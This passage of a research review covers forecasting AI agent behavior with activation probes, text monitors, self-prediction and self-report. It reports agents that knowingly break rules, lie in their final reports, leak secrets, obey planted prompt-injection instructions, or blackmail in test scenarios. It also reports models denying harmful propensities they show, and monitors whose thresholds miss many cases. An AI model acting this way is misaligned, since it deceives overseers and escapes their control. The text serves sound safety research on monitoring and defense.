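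Probes can also predict features of a whole answer. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used slightly more complex probes on activations from the end of the prompt to predict how long the answer would be, how many steps a solution would take, which animal would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. The probes' accuracy fell midway through the model's answer and recovered toward the end. The probes also predicted the length of an answer much better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

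These results don't prove that a model has made a plan. Activations at the end of a prompt depend only on the prompt and the model's weights, so a probe can do well by recognizing the type of request. For example, a simple question usually gets a short answer, and a request that matches an available tool usually leads to a tool call. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the features they found affect what the model writes. A stricter test would use nearly identical tasks and compare the probe with forecasters that see only the text.

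### Two versions of each task

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) introduces such a test, CAPE-Bench. It has 24 task templates in eight families, covering areas such as access rights, credentials and deletion, and its tools never touch a real system. Every task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line in a policy or a message from a file's owner. That fact permits a critical action in one version and forbids it in the other.

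In one task, an agent has to bring a company's cloud bill below $5,000 a month without deleting customer data. Stopping a development cluster, a group of servers, would save enough. In the unauthorized version, the agent looks up the cluster and learns that another team has reserved it for a customer demo and that nobody may stop it. In one run, the model Muse-Glimmer-30B wrote in its reasoning that it needed permission, then stopped the cluster anyway. The researchers call this an informed violation because the agent had already read that the cluster must not be stopped.

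The authorized versions are needed for training as well as testing. If the negative examples had included only the agent's other actions, such as requesting a cost report, the probe could have succeeded by recognizing the command to stop a cluster, and it would have flagged that command even when the agent was allowed to use it. The negative examples therefore also included the same action from the authorized version, so that the probe had to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses. AUROC was calculated separately for each model and template, because a probe could otherwise score well just by recognizing the templates in which violations were common.

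*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* shows what can happen when a probe is trained without authorized examples. In the training episodes, one agent repeatedly asks another for a secret, such as an access token, which the second agent's operator has told it never to share. In new episodes where sharing was sometimes allowed, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of disclosures made right after the agent read the secret, whether or not they were allowed.

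### From the decisive fact to the command

Fayyazi and colleagues tested four open-weight models: Gemma-4, gpt-oss-20b, Muse-Glimmer and Qwen3.8-27B. They compared the probe with two forecasters that used only the text of the agent's history and reasoning. One was a classifier trained on the words in that text, with the same labels as the probe. The other was a language model that read the text without special training. The table shows their AUROC on new scenarios.

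| Moment and comparison | Probe | Text classifier | Language-model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent reads the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Before the command, compared with other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Before the command, compared with the same action when authorized | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Before the command, all comparisons together | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

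The two versions of a task are identical until the agent reads the decisive fact, so no forecaster can tell them apart before then. Just afterward, the probe did only slightly better than guessing. It did beat both text forecasters in preregistered comparisons, meaning that the researchers had fixed the tests before collecting the data. Much of its small advantage came from cases where the violation was the agent's next action. In those cases the probe's AUROC was 0.73, close to the monitor's 0.76. When the violation came later, the probe's AUROC was 0.55.

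The probe did best after the agent had finished reasoning but before it wrote the tool call, flagging 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of authorized critical actions. But by then the agent has usually explained what it is about to do, so a reader of the text can see it too. The probe did not pass the preregistered tests of whether it beat the text forecasters on all comparisons together. The text forecasters were better at telling a violation from its authorized twin, probably because the permission is written in the text. The probe was better at separating violations from the agent's other actions.

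The text classifier also outperformed the probe while the agent was still working toward the violation. Two actions before the violation, the classifier's AUROC was 0.714 and the probe's was 0.660. One action before, they were close, at 0.778 and 0.756. These figures cover only agents that took other substantial actions between reading the fact and breaking the rule. Half of the violators took at least two such actions.

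Informed violations occurred in 2% to 13% of episodes, depending on the model. If a probe detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the other episodes, about 16% of its flags would be correct at the 2% rate and 57% at the 13% rate.

A monitor with a high AUROC can also miss many cases at the threshold someone would actually use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that combined activations with observable information on several benchmarks. On one, the AUROC was 0.957, but a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms caught only 64% of the cases. On another, the AUROC was only 0.935, but the same kind of threshold caught 72%. A third had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. Even if none of them had triggered an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as about 12%, so the paper had the monitor abstain instead of reporting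 a rate of zero.

Fayyazi and colleagues also tried to forecast whether an agent that had broken a rule would lie about it in its final report. In ordinary episodes, the probe's AUROC just before the report was 0.67, compared with 0.76 for the text classifier, but that difference could be due to chance. One visible sign of a coming lie was that the agent asked for permission as if it had not yet acted. Among 1,081 informed violations, 70% of agents that did this then gave a false report, compared with 8% of the others. Part of that gap arises because Muse-Glimmer often did both. After adjusting for the model and template, a false report was 2.8 times as likely when the agent had made such a request.

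### How much warning a probe can give

*The Agent Knew* and *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* used different tasks, but in both the forecast was strong only at the last step. In the second experiment, requests for a secret continued for up to 20 rounds, and the agent often refused several times before giving in. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the probe's AUROC was 0.96 for identifying the call that leaked the secret, 0.75 one call earlier, and 0.53 for predicting whether the agent would ever leak it. These scores compared only cases from the same scenario and round, so the tendency for leaks to happen early could not raise them.

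On separate test episodes, the probe flagged 31 of 38 leaks just before they happened, and 24% of its flags were correct. Its AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for a simple classifier trained on the words of the latest message and 0.75 for a language model that wasn't trained on labeled examples. Most of the probe's advantage over the language model therefore came from training on labeled examples, which a text classifier can also use.

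An early forecast may be weak because the probe misses a decision the agent has already made, or because the agent has not made one yet. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, found a way to measure the second possibility. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails, files and other data that an agent reads. They replayed each episode up to the point where the agent read the planted instruction, then ran the agent from there several times and recorded how often it obeyed. From this they calculated

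V = Var[p(s)] / (m(1 − m))

where p(s) is the chance of obeying in situation s and m is the average chance over all situations. V is the share of the variation in outcomes that the situation already settles. It equals 1 if the agent always does the same thing in a given situation, and 0 if the chance is the same in every situation.

Suppose an agent obeys 90% of the time in half the situations and 10% of the time in the other half. The average rate is 50%, so V is 0.4² divided by 0.25, or 0.64. A forecaster that knew both rates exactly would have an AUROC of 0.90 but would still mispredict about one run in ten, because nothing available at that moment shows which runs will be exceptions.

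For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it, so when the model reasoned, a substantial part of the outcome was still undetermined after the agent had read the instruction. On the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning determined about a third of that remaining part, and the first 70% determined 62% of it. The amount determined early differed between models, so these figures can't simply be applied to the agents in CAPE-Bench.

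Routine choices may be settled much earlier. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that their probe's prediction of the tool decision before any reasoning matched its prediction at the end of reasoning more than 80% of the time. When the outcome is still open, it makes sense to predict the probability that the model will act in a certain way. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) trained a linear probe to predict this probability from partly finished reasoning, and the probe's errors were much smaller than those from always predicting the average.

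Jia and colleagues' preregistered claim that probes would detect the agent's decision earlier than text classifiers failed in all five settings they tested. They got better forecasts by letting the agent continue four times from its unfinished reasoning and asking another language model whether the resulting tool calls followed a planted instruction. With GPT-5 as the judge, these forecasts were never significantly worse than the estimated limit for any forecaster reading the same reasoning. This method is a short rollout of the real agent and needs no probe, but each forecast requires four extra continuations and, if they extend beyond the next tool call, a safe copy of the environment to run them in.

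### Stopping flagged actions

Fayyazi and colleagues next used their probe to screen the agent's proposed actions. When the probe flagged one, the software discarded that turn and had the agent rewrite it with its activations shifted away from violations. They calculated the shift by running the agent several times from the same point and comparing the activations in runs that broke the rule with those in runs that did not.

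The researchers tested the gate by restarting recorded episodes just before a violation. Gemma-4 broke the rule again on that turn in 41% of cases without the gate and 5.5% with it. When the episodes continued for six more turns, 70% of the violations that a one-turn test would have counted as prevented happened later anyway. The agent still had the same task and history, so it often proposed the forbidden action again.

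Checking every action worked better, but repeated false alarms prevented some authorized work. In a third version, the software rewrote the first flagged turn and sent any later flagged action to an approver before it could run. Each pair in the table gives the share of restarted episodes in which the agent eventually broke the rule, first without the gate and then with it.

| Agent | Rewrite every flagged action | Rewrite the first, then ask an approver |
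|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 68% → 15% | 70% → 9% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% → 5% | 41% → 7% |
| Muse-Glimmer | 38% → 17% | 35% → 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% → 63% | 78% → 60% |

These rates are much higher than the 2% to 13% in ordinary episodes because every restarted episode had originally contained a violation. With the approver, all four agents completed almost exactly as much authorized work as they did without a gate. But the approver was a program applying each scenario's own permission rule, so it had better information than most human reviewers would. A language model in the same role matched the program's decisions on only 61% of 521 requests, mostly because it denied actions the program had approved. When the language model could pass unclear cases to a person, it did so about a quarter of the time, and by the researchers' calculations this recovered most of the lost work.

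For gpt-oss-20b, good forecasts did not always lead to good interventions, because rewriting a flagged turn often failed to change what the agent did. On the first turn, a gate using the language-model monitor prevented about as many violations as one using the probe, and the preregistered test of whether the probe prevented more did not pass. The probe's clear advantage was speed, at less than a tenth of a second per action compared with 33 seconds for the monitor.

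### Tasks unlike the training data

To test the probe on unfamiliar kinds of rules, Fayyazi and colleagues retrained it with each of the eight task families left out in turn, then tested it on the missing family. The AUROC for separating violations from authorized uses of the same action was 0.81, compared with 0.90 when the training data included all families, a larger drop than the 0.05 they had set in advance as acceptable. For rules about access rights and deletion, the AUROC was still 0.90. For rules about budgets and service limits, it fell from 0.97 to 0.64, perhaps because those rules contain little about permission.

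The probe failed on AgentDojo's planted instructions. At a threshold that allowed 10% false alarms, it flagged only 7% of the actions that gpt-oss-20b took on an attacker's behalf. The attack presents the instruction as a message from the user, and the agent rarely expressed doubt about it. The researchers conclude that their probe detects whether the agent believes an action is unauthorized, so it misses cases where an attacker has fooled the agent.

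Retraining the probe on 29 AgentDojo tasks largely solved this problem. The retrained probe flagged 88% to 89% of the attacker's actions at the same false-alarm rate. On 68 new tasks, the gate cut the share of successful attacks from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss-20b, without reducing useful work. Retraining doesn't always help. A retrained probe could not identify violations in a set of airline customer-service cases where agents broke the policy without realizing it.

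### Foreseeing harm from steps that look acceptable

In CAPE-Bench, one command breaks one rule, and the agent has usually read that rule. Some harmful plans instead consist mostly of steps that would each pass a check. *PreAct-Bench* gives the example of someone running university admissions who publishes criteria, adjusts the scoring weights and discusses how well applicants fit with particular faculty members. Each step is normal, but together they can help that person admit candidates chosen in advance.

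The benchmark contains pairs of action sequences that GPT-5-mini wrote for the same task, one honest and one with a hidden unethical goal. Wording that gave the goal away was then replaced. The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall and was also used for the blue tile in the Sokoban study. On an evenly split test, labeling every sequence unethical would score 0.667, and the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored exactly that in every domain.

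People scored 0.907, Gemma3-27B 0.839 and GPT-5.4 0.815. Models built to detect unsafe content scored between 0.175 and 0.261, far below the score of the program that flags everything. A probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.774. The probe had no special access to the agent's intentions, because Llama was only reading a story that another model had written. Scores generally rose as forecasters saw more of the steps leading up to the openly unethical step.

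Asking the models to reason first usually made them worse at this task. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score fell from 0.796 to 0.588. In their reasoning, this model and related ones often treated a formal procedure as proof of good intent, or judged each step separately and missed the pattern.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical sequences. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but if 8% of sequences were unethical, about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. No model for which the paper reports these rates caught at least 75% of the unethical sequences while keeping precision at 70% or more.

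The human score probably somewhat overestimates what people can do, because the researchers excluded annotators whose F1 was below 0.3. The remaining annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The sequences were also synthetic and five to ten steps long, whereas a coding agent may take hundreds of steps, with the preparation spread thinly among ordinary work.

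## Language models trained to predict themselves

A forecaster can ask an agent what it would do without having access to its internals or the many labeled examples needed to train a probe on its activations. But a language model can describe its own behavior plausibly from what it has read about other language models, so its answer may reveal little about that model. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make these self-predictions accurate, and whether the trained models had privileged access to information about themselves.

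### Predicting an answer without giving it

The researchers gave a model ordinary prompts and recorded its answers. They then presented prompts as hypothetical and asked the model to predict one property of its answer, such as the second character. If the prompt asks for the next country in a list and the model would answer "Honduras", the correct prediction is "o". They also asked whether the answer would favor a short-term or a long-term option.

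The model has to give a property of its answer because it could give the whole answer just by responding to the original prompt. The letter "o" is not a natural response to a list of countries, so to get it right, the model must in some way settle on "Honduras" and extract the letter before writing anything.

Language models were not good at predicting their own behavior without training, so Binder and colleagues finetuned GPT-4, GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, training each model further on facts about its own behavior. For comparison, they finetuned other models on the same facts. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, was right 31.8% of the time, although it is generally the more capable model. In another pairing, the model trained on its own behavior scored 49.4% and the other model 36.6%.

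Some properties, such as a letter, have many possible values, so a score below 50% can be far better than guessing. But the models trained to predict themselves were still wrong about half the time. They were better calibrated than the other models trained to predict them.

### Does the model know something others cannot learn?

Binder and colleagues conclude that the models have privileged access to their own behavior. In the case of Llama, that inference depends on four premises:

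1. Llama and GPT-4o learned from the same evidence about Llama.
2. GPT-4o could learn as much from that evidence as Llama could.
3. Llama was not just reciting facts about itself that it had memorized during finetuning.
4. Llama's advantage came from access to itself, and a model that closely resembled Llama would not have had the same advantage.

Both models had the same evidence by design, since they trained on the same examples. GPT-4o had no obvious disadvantage in learning from them, and its greater general ability should have helped. More training data did not close the gap, because accuracy at predicting another model leveled off at 35.2%. A different training method might still have worked better.

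To test whether a model that had learned to predict itself relied on memorized facts about its behavior, the researchers changed that behavior through further finetuning, without giving the model new examples of self-prediction. If it did rely on memorized facts, it should have kept predicting its old behavior. Instead, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. The predictions therefore depended at least partly on the model's current behavior, though almost two-thirds of them were wrong.

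The premise about resemblance is the weakest. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) points out that any model is more similar to itself than to another model. If GPT-4o and Llama behave differently because they were trained on different text, that alone may make GPT-4o a poor predictor of Llama. A model very similar to Llama might predict Llama as well as Llama predicts itself, without any access to Llama's internals.

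Their own experiment controlled for resemblance. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the researchers could measure which sentence each model favored and by how much. They also asked each model in words which sentence was better. For every pairing of 21 open models, they checked how well model A's stated preferences matched its own probabilities and how well they matched model B's.

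A model's stated preferences tended to match the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But they did not match its own probabilities measurably better than those of a near twin, which differed only in the random numbers that started its training. The correlation between a model's stated preferences and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Misunderstanding the questions does not explain the low correlation, since the models usually favored the grammatical sentence in both their stated preferences and their probabilities. An experiment on which of two words should come next in a text also found no advantage for a model reporting on itself.

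Song and colleagues did no finetuning, so their objection does not refute *Looking Inward*, and they acknowledge that larger or closed models might succeed where theirs failed. But the objection does identify a missing control, which is to finetune a model nearly identical to Llama on the same facts about Llama. If that model scored about 48%, resemblance would explain the result. If it scored about 32%, the case for privileged access would be much stronger.

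The behavior-change test provides part of that control, because it compares two closely related versions of a model, one before and one after extra finetuning. The later version still predicted its own behavior better than it predicted the earlier version's. But the researchers had deliberately made the two versions behave differently, so they were not nearly identical.

If resemblance is enough to predict an agent's actions, a company could question an earlier version of the agent instead of relying on the agent's own account. But the earlier version might share the problem the company is looking for.

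### Self-prediction without introspection

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may predict themselves by self-simulation. Under this hypothesis, the network computes its answer as usual, then outputs the second letter instead of the whole word. This resembles the Sokoban forecasts that ran the agent in a world model, except that the simulation takes place inside the agent.

Self-simulation would be privileged access, because an outsider who sees only the prompt cannot do it. Whether it is introspection depends on the definition. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say introspection requires what they call second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own processing, such as the fact that it is guessing. Working out "Honduras" and extracting a letter involves no such representation. They also note that the ability appeared only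 after finetuning, which may have created a special mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general one. On Lindsey's similar reading of the evidence, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model can have privileged access to abstractions it has learned without having any mechanism for inspecting its own states.

These objections limit what the experiment can show about machine minds, but they matter less for forecasting. A company that wants to know what its agent will do can use a finetuned mechanism that works, whether or not it counts as introspection. The advantage also disappears on some tasks, which is a more serious problem for a forecaster. Binder and colleagues found no advantage when they asked models whether hints or follow-up questions would sway their answers. Later work on hints has had mixed results.

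In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a much wider range of behavior. Their system looks for odd responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. The researchers turned many such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a model's behavior.

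They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. These models are small, so the result may not hold for larger ones. This task is also probably harder to solve by self-simulation than the task of naming a letter, because the model would have to predict its response to the edited prompt and compare that with the response it had already given.

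Training improved self-prediction, even on conversations from a source outside the training data. But the trained models only about matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training. Their AUROC was within 0.03 of Opus's on every set of questions built from these experiments. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model given a model's measured history even predicted that model's behavior better than the model itself did.

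### Objections to other experiments

Some well-known criticisms of AI introspection concern experiments with a different design. Singh and colleagues re-examined tests in which researchers compute a label from a model's activations, show the model some labeled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Simple classifiers that saw only the input, before the network had processed it, did at least as well as the models, so success on these tests need not mean that a model is reading its own activations.

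In a related test, a model had to predict how strongly it held a belief that the prompt contradicted. For example, the prompt might say that the capital of France is Rome, when the model would otherwise answer Paris. Llama 3 70B chose the correct label for the strength of its original belief, from three options, 46% of the time. A classifier that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time, so the test could not show that Llama had used private information.

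*Looking Inward* guards against this problem by using GPT-4o as a forecaster that saw only the input and learned from the same labels. If the prompt alone had been enough, GPT-4o should have done about as well as Llama. Singh and colleagues accept that the design meets their condition for privileged access.

Another criticism applies to models that judge themselves by text they have already written. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked four models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature, the setting for randomness, was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one. Their reports about themselves were no more accurate than other models' guesses about the same kind of sentence, and neither beat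 chance. The models in *Looking Inward* could not make this mistake, because they had to predict an answer before there was any text to judge.

Lindsey tested whether a model notices a change to its current state, rather than whether it can forecast its own answers. He added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. When Singh and colleagues ran a version of this test on open models, some also reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. Those models may have been detecting that something was unusual, rather than that anyone had altered their activations.

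### Explanations as a forecasting aid

A model can also help a forecaster indirectly. If it explains one decision, someone else may be able to predict its next one. Researchers measure this help by simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) divides the gain in accuracy from seeing an explanation by the share of predictions that were wrong without it, because a forecaster who is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 percentage points and the normalized gain is 30%, meaning that explanations removed a net 30% of the errors.

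The study tested 18 models on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as forecasters. Each forecaster saw a case and the tested model's decision, then predicted that model's decision on a similar case that usually differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. For 7,000 pairs of cases, the forecasters made predictions with and without the tested model's explanation.

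Explanations helped for every model tested, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalized gains of 11% to 36.5%. Some errors were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. A forecaster who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have had a normalized gain of only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from the explanations.

An explanation might help only because it gives sensible reasons for a decision, regardless of which model wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had made the same decision. The table gives the normalized gain.

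| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were consistently better than outsiders' explanations, but the outsiders' still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. If forecasters are wrong 30% of the time without help, the largest difference in the table, for GPT-5, amounts to about 1.3 percentage points of accuracy.

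The researchers take the difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Part of it could come from the reasoning that most of these models write before they answer, which the outsiders did not see. Gemma 3 does no such reasoning and still shows an advantage, but resemblance could explain that. The researchers allowed only outside explanations from other model families, which excluded the models most likely to be similar, so the objection about near twins applies here at least as strongly as it does to *Looking Inward*.

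Explanations can also make forecasts worse. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five forecasters to the wrong prediction. The share was highest for very small models and about 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

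Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted the opposite. Moral dilemmas of this kind had the lowest normalized gain of the seven sets of cases, at 6%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes. Mayne and colleagues caution that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also did not test models that had a reason to hide their motives.

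People seem to benefit less from a model's explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from considering the question a second time, but gaining so much confidence and so little accuracy could be dangerous for someone deciding whether to let an agent proceed.

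The volunteers' comments show that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, and misled when they contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Among the language models that Hong and Roth used as forecasters, weak models gained about 30 percentage points and strong models about 15. These figures are hard to compare with the human result because the models could decline to guess and an explanation may have encouraged them to answer more often.

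Training models to explain themselves has not yet solved the problem of predicting their actions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on explanations that their experiments had supported. The trained models' explanations helped weak forecasters but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The researchers also gave forecasters two tools that describe a model's activations in words and a third that answers questions about them. Forecasters did no better with any of these tools than when they read the conversation alone.

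### Short answers and long tasks

Self-prediction in *Looking Inward* worked only for short answers. For some properties of longer answers, the trained models did no better than always guessing the most common value. Self-simulation would explain this, since a network may be able to compute one word before it starts writing, but probably not a whole story. The training also did not clearly improve the models' scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests more broadly whether a model has accurate information about itself and its circumstances.

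The activations may still contain the information needed to predict a long answer, as Dong and colleagues' probes showed for an answer's length. A forecaster may therefore still be able to find information about a model's future behavior by other means when the model fails to report it.

An agent predicting its own later actions must also predict how its environment will respond, a difficulty that better self-knowledge would not remove. To predict its fiftieth command, a coding agent would have to simulate both itself and the server's replies to the first 49, and errors in either simulation would compound.

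Forecasts are also least useful for short answers. Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a process should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method available to an outsider that takes the same amount of computation. Anyone with access to Llama can give it the real prompt and look at the second letter of the answer, which takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction and is far more accurate. A prediction is useful when the real action would be slow, expensive or impossible to undo, but these experiments mostly tested single letters, choices between two options and yes-or-no decisions about short written cases.

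Some of the behavior that Karvonen and colleagues studied was closer to what a safety team would want to foresee. In one conversation, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the experiments traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". But the model saw its original response and had to judge whether a different prompt would have changed what it did, so the study did not test whether a model could predict such behavior beforehand.

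## Asking twelve models how they would behave

A company deciding whether to release an agent could ask it how often it would lie under pressure or use a tool that its instructions forbid. Asking would take almost no effort, and the questions could cover long or risky tasks that are hard to test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar put such questions to twelve language models and compared the answers with what the models did. They used six small or mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each counted twice because they ran it with and without reasoning. *Looking Inward* had trained models to predict features of single answers, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked models with no special training to predict rates over many cases.

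### The sycophancy test

One of the study's nine tests measures sycophancy, defined here as giving up a correct answer because a user disagrees. The questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A model answers 20 questions in each subject, and whenever it is right, the user then insists that a different option is correct. The model's measured sycophancy rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it abandons.

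The researchers then described the situation to the model and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would switch. They scored the forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates across subjects, so a model did well if it forecast more switching in the subjects where it switched more. Like the correlations in the Veo tests, the score doesn't depend on the overall level of the forecasts. Llama-3.3-70B forecast 0% for every subject, which counts as a score of zero.

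A model could score well without self-knowledge if it had read that AI assistants give way more easily in some subjects than in others, because its forecast would then fit any assistant. The researchers therefore asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also compared each model's behavior with the forecasts other models made about themselves and with those models' measured behavior. Singh and colleagues used the same logic when they gave a classifier only the input. As predictions of Llama's behavior, the other models' average measured rates scored 0.37, while Llama's own forecasts scored 0.20, even after it had seen the exact test questions.

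Nobody could score a perfect 1, because 20 questions give only a rough estimate of a rate. If a model gets all 20 right and its true rate of switching is 30%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Suppose that the true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points. A forecaster who knew every true rate would then score

√(15² / (15² + 10²)) ≈ 0.83

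Blandfort and Pawar used simulation to estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, for each model and test. They dropped any combination with a ceiling below about 0.71, where noise accounts for more than half of the variation in the measured rates.

### Forecasts that fit any assistant

The other eight tests covered accuracy on the same MMLU questions, demographic bias in decisions such as loans, choosing a wrong exam answer because it earns more points, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools under pressure (PropensityBench), two measures from an airline customer-service task, and Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios, in which a model may blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. The table gives the average correlation over all nine tests, or over eight for the forecasts based on past rates.

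| What the forecaster saw | Whose behavior it forecast, or who answered | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The same measured rates | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
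| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | Nobody; the average serves as the forecast | 0.53 |

The forecasts improved when the models had more information, but not when they were asked about themselves instead of AI agents in general. With the exact items, forecasts about AI agents in general scored slightly higher than self-forecasts, and the 95% interval for the difference puts any advantage for self-forecasts at 0.03 at most. The typical self-forecast based on the exact items reached only 27% of its noise ceiling.

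The score of 0.35 for other models' self-forecasts is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because averaging many forecasts reduces random error. The average could therefore predict a model's behavior better than the model's own forecast does, even if no other model knew that model especially well. Comparing single models avoids this problem. Each model's forecasts correlated 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with that of the others.

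If all models behaved alike, there would be nothing for self-knowledge to add. The researchers estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behavior was its own, using

share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. With r at 0.6 and c at 0.8, for example, the share would be 44%. It was only about 4% for MMLU accuracy, since models find the same subjects hard, but about 97% for breaking the airline's policy.

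The airline test, in which a simulated customer keeps demanding something that the policy forbids, therefore left the most room for self-knowledge. Self-forecasts scored 0.11 there, compared with −0.09 for the question about agents in general. This is only weak evidence of self-knowledge, because each model had just seven conditions to forecast. The test was also harder than the sycophancy test because the model saw only the opening state of an episode that could run for 40 steps. It would have had to predict the customer's replies as well as its own, and predicting the customer has little to do with self-knowledge.

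One other result showed a trace of private information. Six of the models saw exact MMLU questions and predicted how another named model would score, and their forecasts matched their own accuracy (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). Reading a question apparently starts the computation that would answer it, much as the self-simulation hypothesis suggests, and the result affects the forecast even when the forecast is about another model. But a related advantage for self-forecasts on this test shrank from 0.17 in the subjects used for development to 0.03 in the held-out subjects.

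Other models' measured behavior was easily the best predictor, but it is often impractical because someone has to run those models through the same situations, and could usually run the new model too. It also cannot be used to identify a model that is dangerous where the others are safe. On the airline policy, where models differed most, this predictor scored −0.09.

### Understating harmful behavior

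Asking a model about itself changed its forecasts. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behavior, forecasts about the model itself averaged 15 percentage points lower than forecasts about AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when the model saw the exact test items. For MMLU accuracy, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the forecast made from a description by 7 points.

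On PropensityBench, every model said it would never use the forbidden tools, and their forecasts were 42 points too low on average. In the agentic misalignment scenarios, the forecasts were 33 points too low, even when the models were given all the emails. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's statement that it would not do something should not reassure anyone.

A forecaster could not fix this just by adding 15 points to each self-forecast or by asking about agents in general instead. In the test of choosing wrong answers to earn points, self-forecasts made from a description were only 2 points too low on average, while forecasts about agents in general were 31 points too high.

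A model asked what it would do tends to forecast exactly zero, seemingly as a statement of policy. When asked about AI agents in general, the same model seems to estimate a frequency. Among paired answers about the same test item, 27% gave zero for the model itself and a higher number for agents in general, and 3% did the reverse. Describing the behavior more precisely could make a model's denial stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast for the exam test fell from 75% to 0% once the question defined the behavior as picking a wrong answer for points.

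The models might have known their true rates and concealed them. To test this, the researchers borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which a respondent sees a list of behaviors and reports only how many apply. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behavior gives a forecast without requiring the model to admit to it. Across four tests and the six smaller models, these forecasts had an average correlation of 0.00 with measured behavior. This makes concealment a less likely explanation for the poor forecasts, but the study could not rule it out.

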